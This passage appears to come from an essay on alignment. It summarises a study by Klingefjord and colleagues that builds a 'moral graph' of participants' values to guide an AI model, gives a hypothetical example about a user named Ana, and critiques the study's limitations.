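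The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value between two others, one judged wiser by other participants and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. On a question about abortion, the value mentioned most often by women with experience of that decision rose in the ranking as more votes came in, although nobody had marked those women as experts.

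For Ana, a developer would interview people who stay up late and people who used to. One card might be about keeping promises to oneself and another about protecting time for oneself. Participants might agree that it is wiser to look for an evening that allows both, and a model trained on the graph would help Ana find one. Unlike a reward model, the graph would let her trace the advice back to the people whose answers produced it.

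The approval figures are impressive, but they measure how people felt about the process, and a fair process can still produce poor advice. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested whether people prefer a model trained on the graph. The stories are the weakest point because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so its assumptions could have influenced the votes, as they acknowledge. All the participants were also American. People in Ana's second community might say that a woman in a story who learns to put the phone away at eleven has become less wise.
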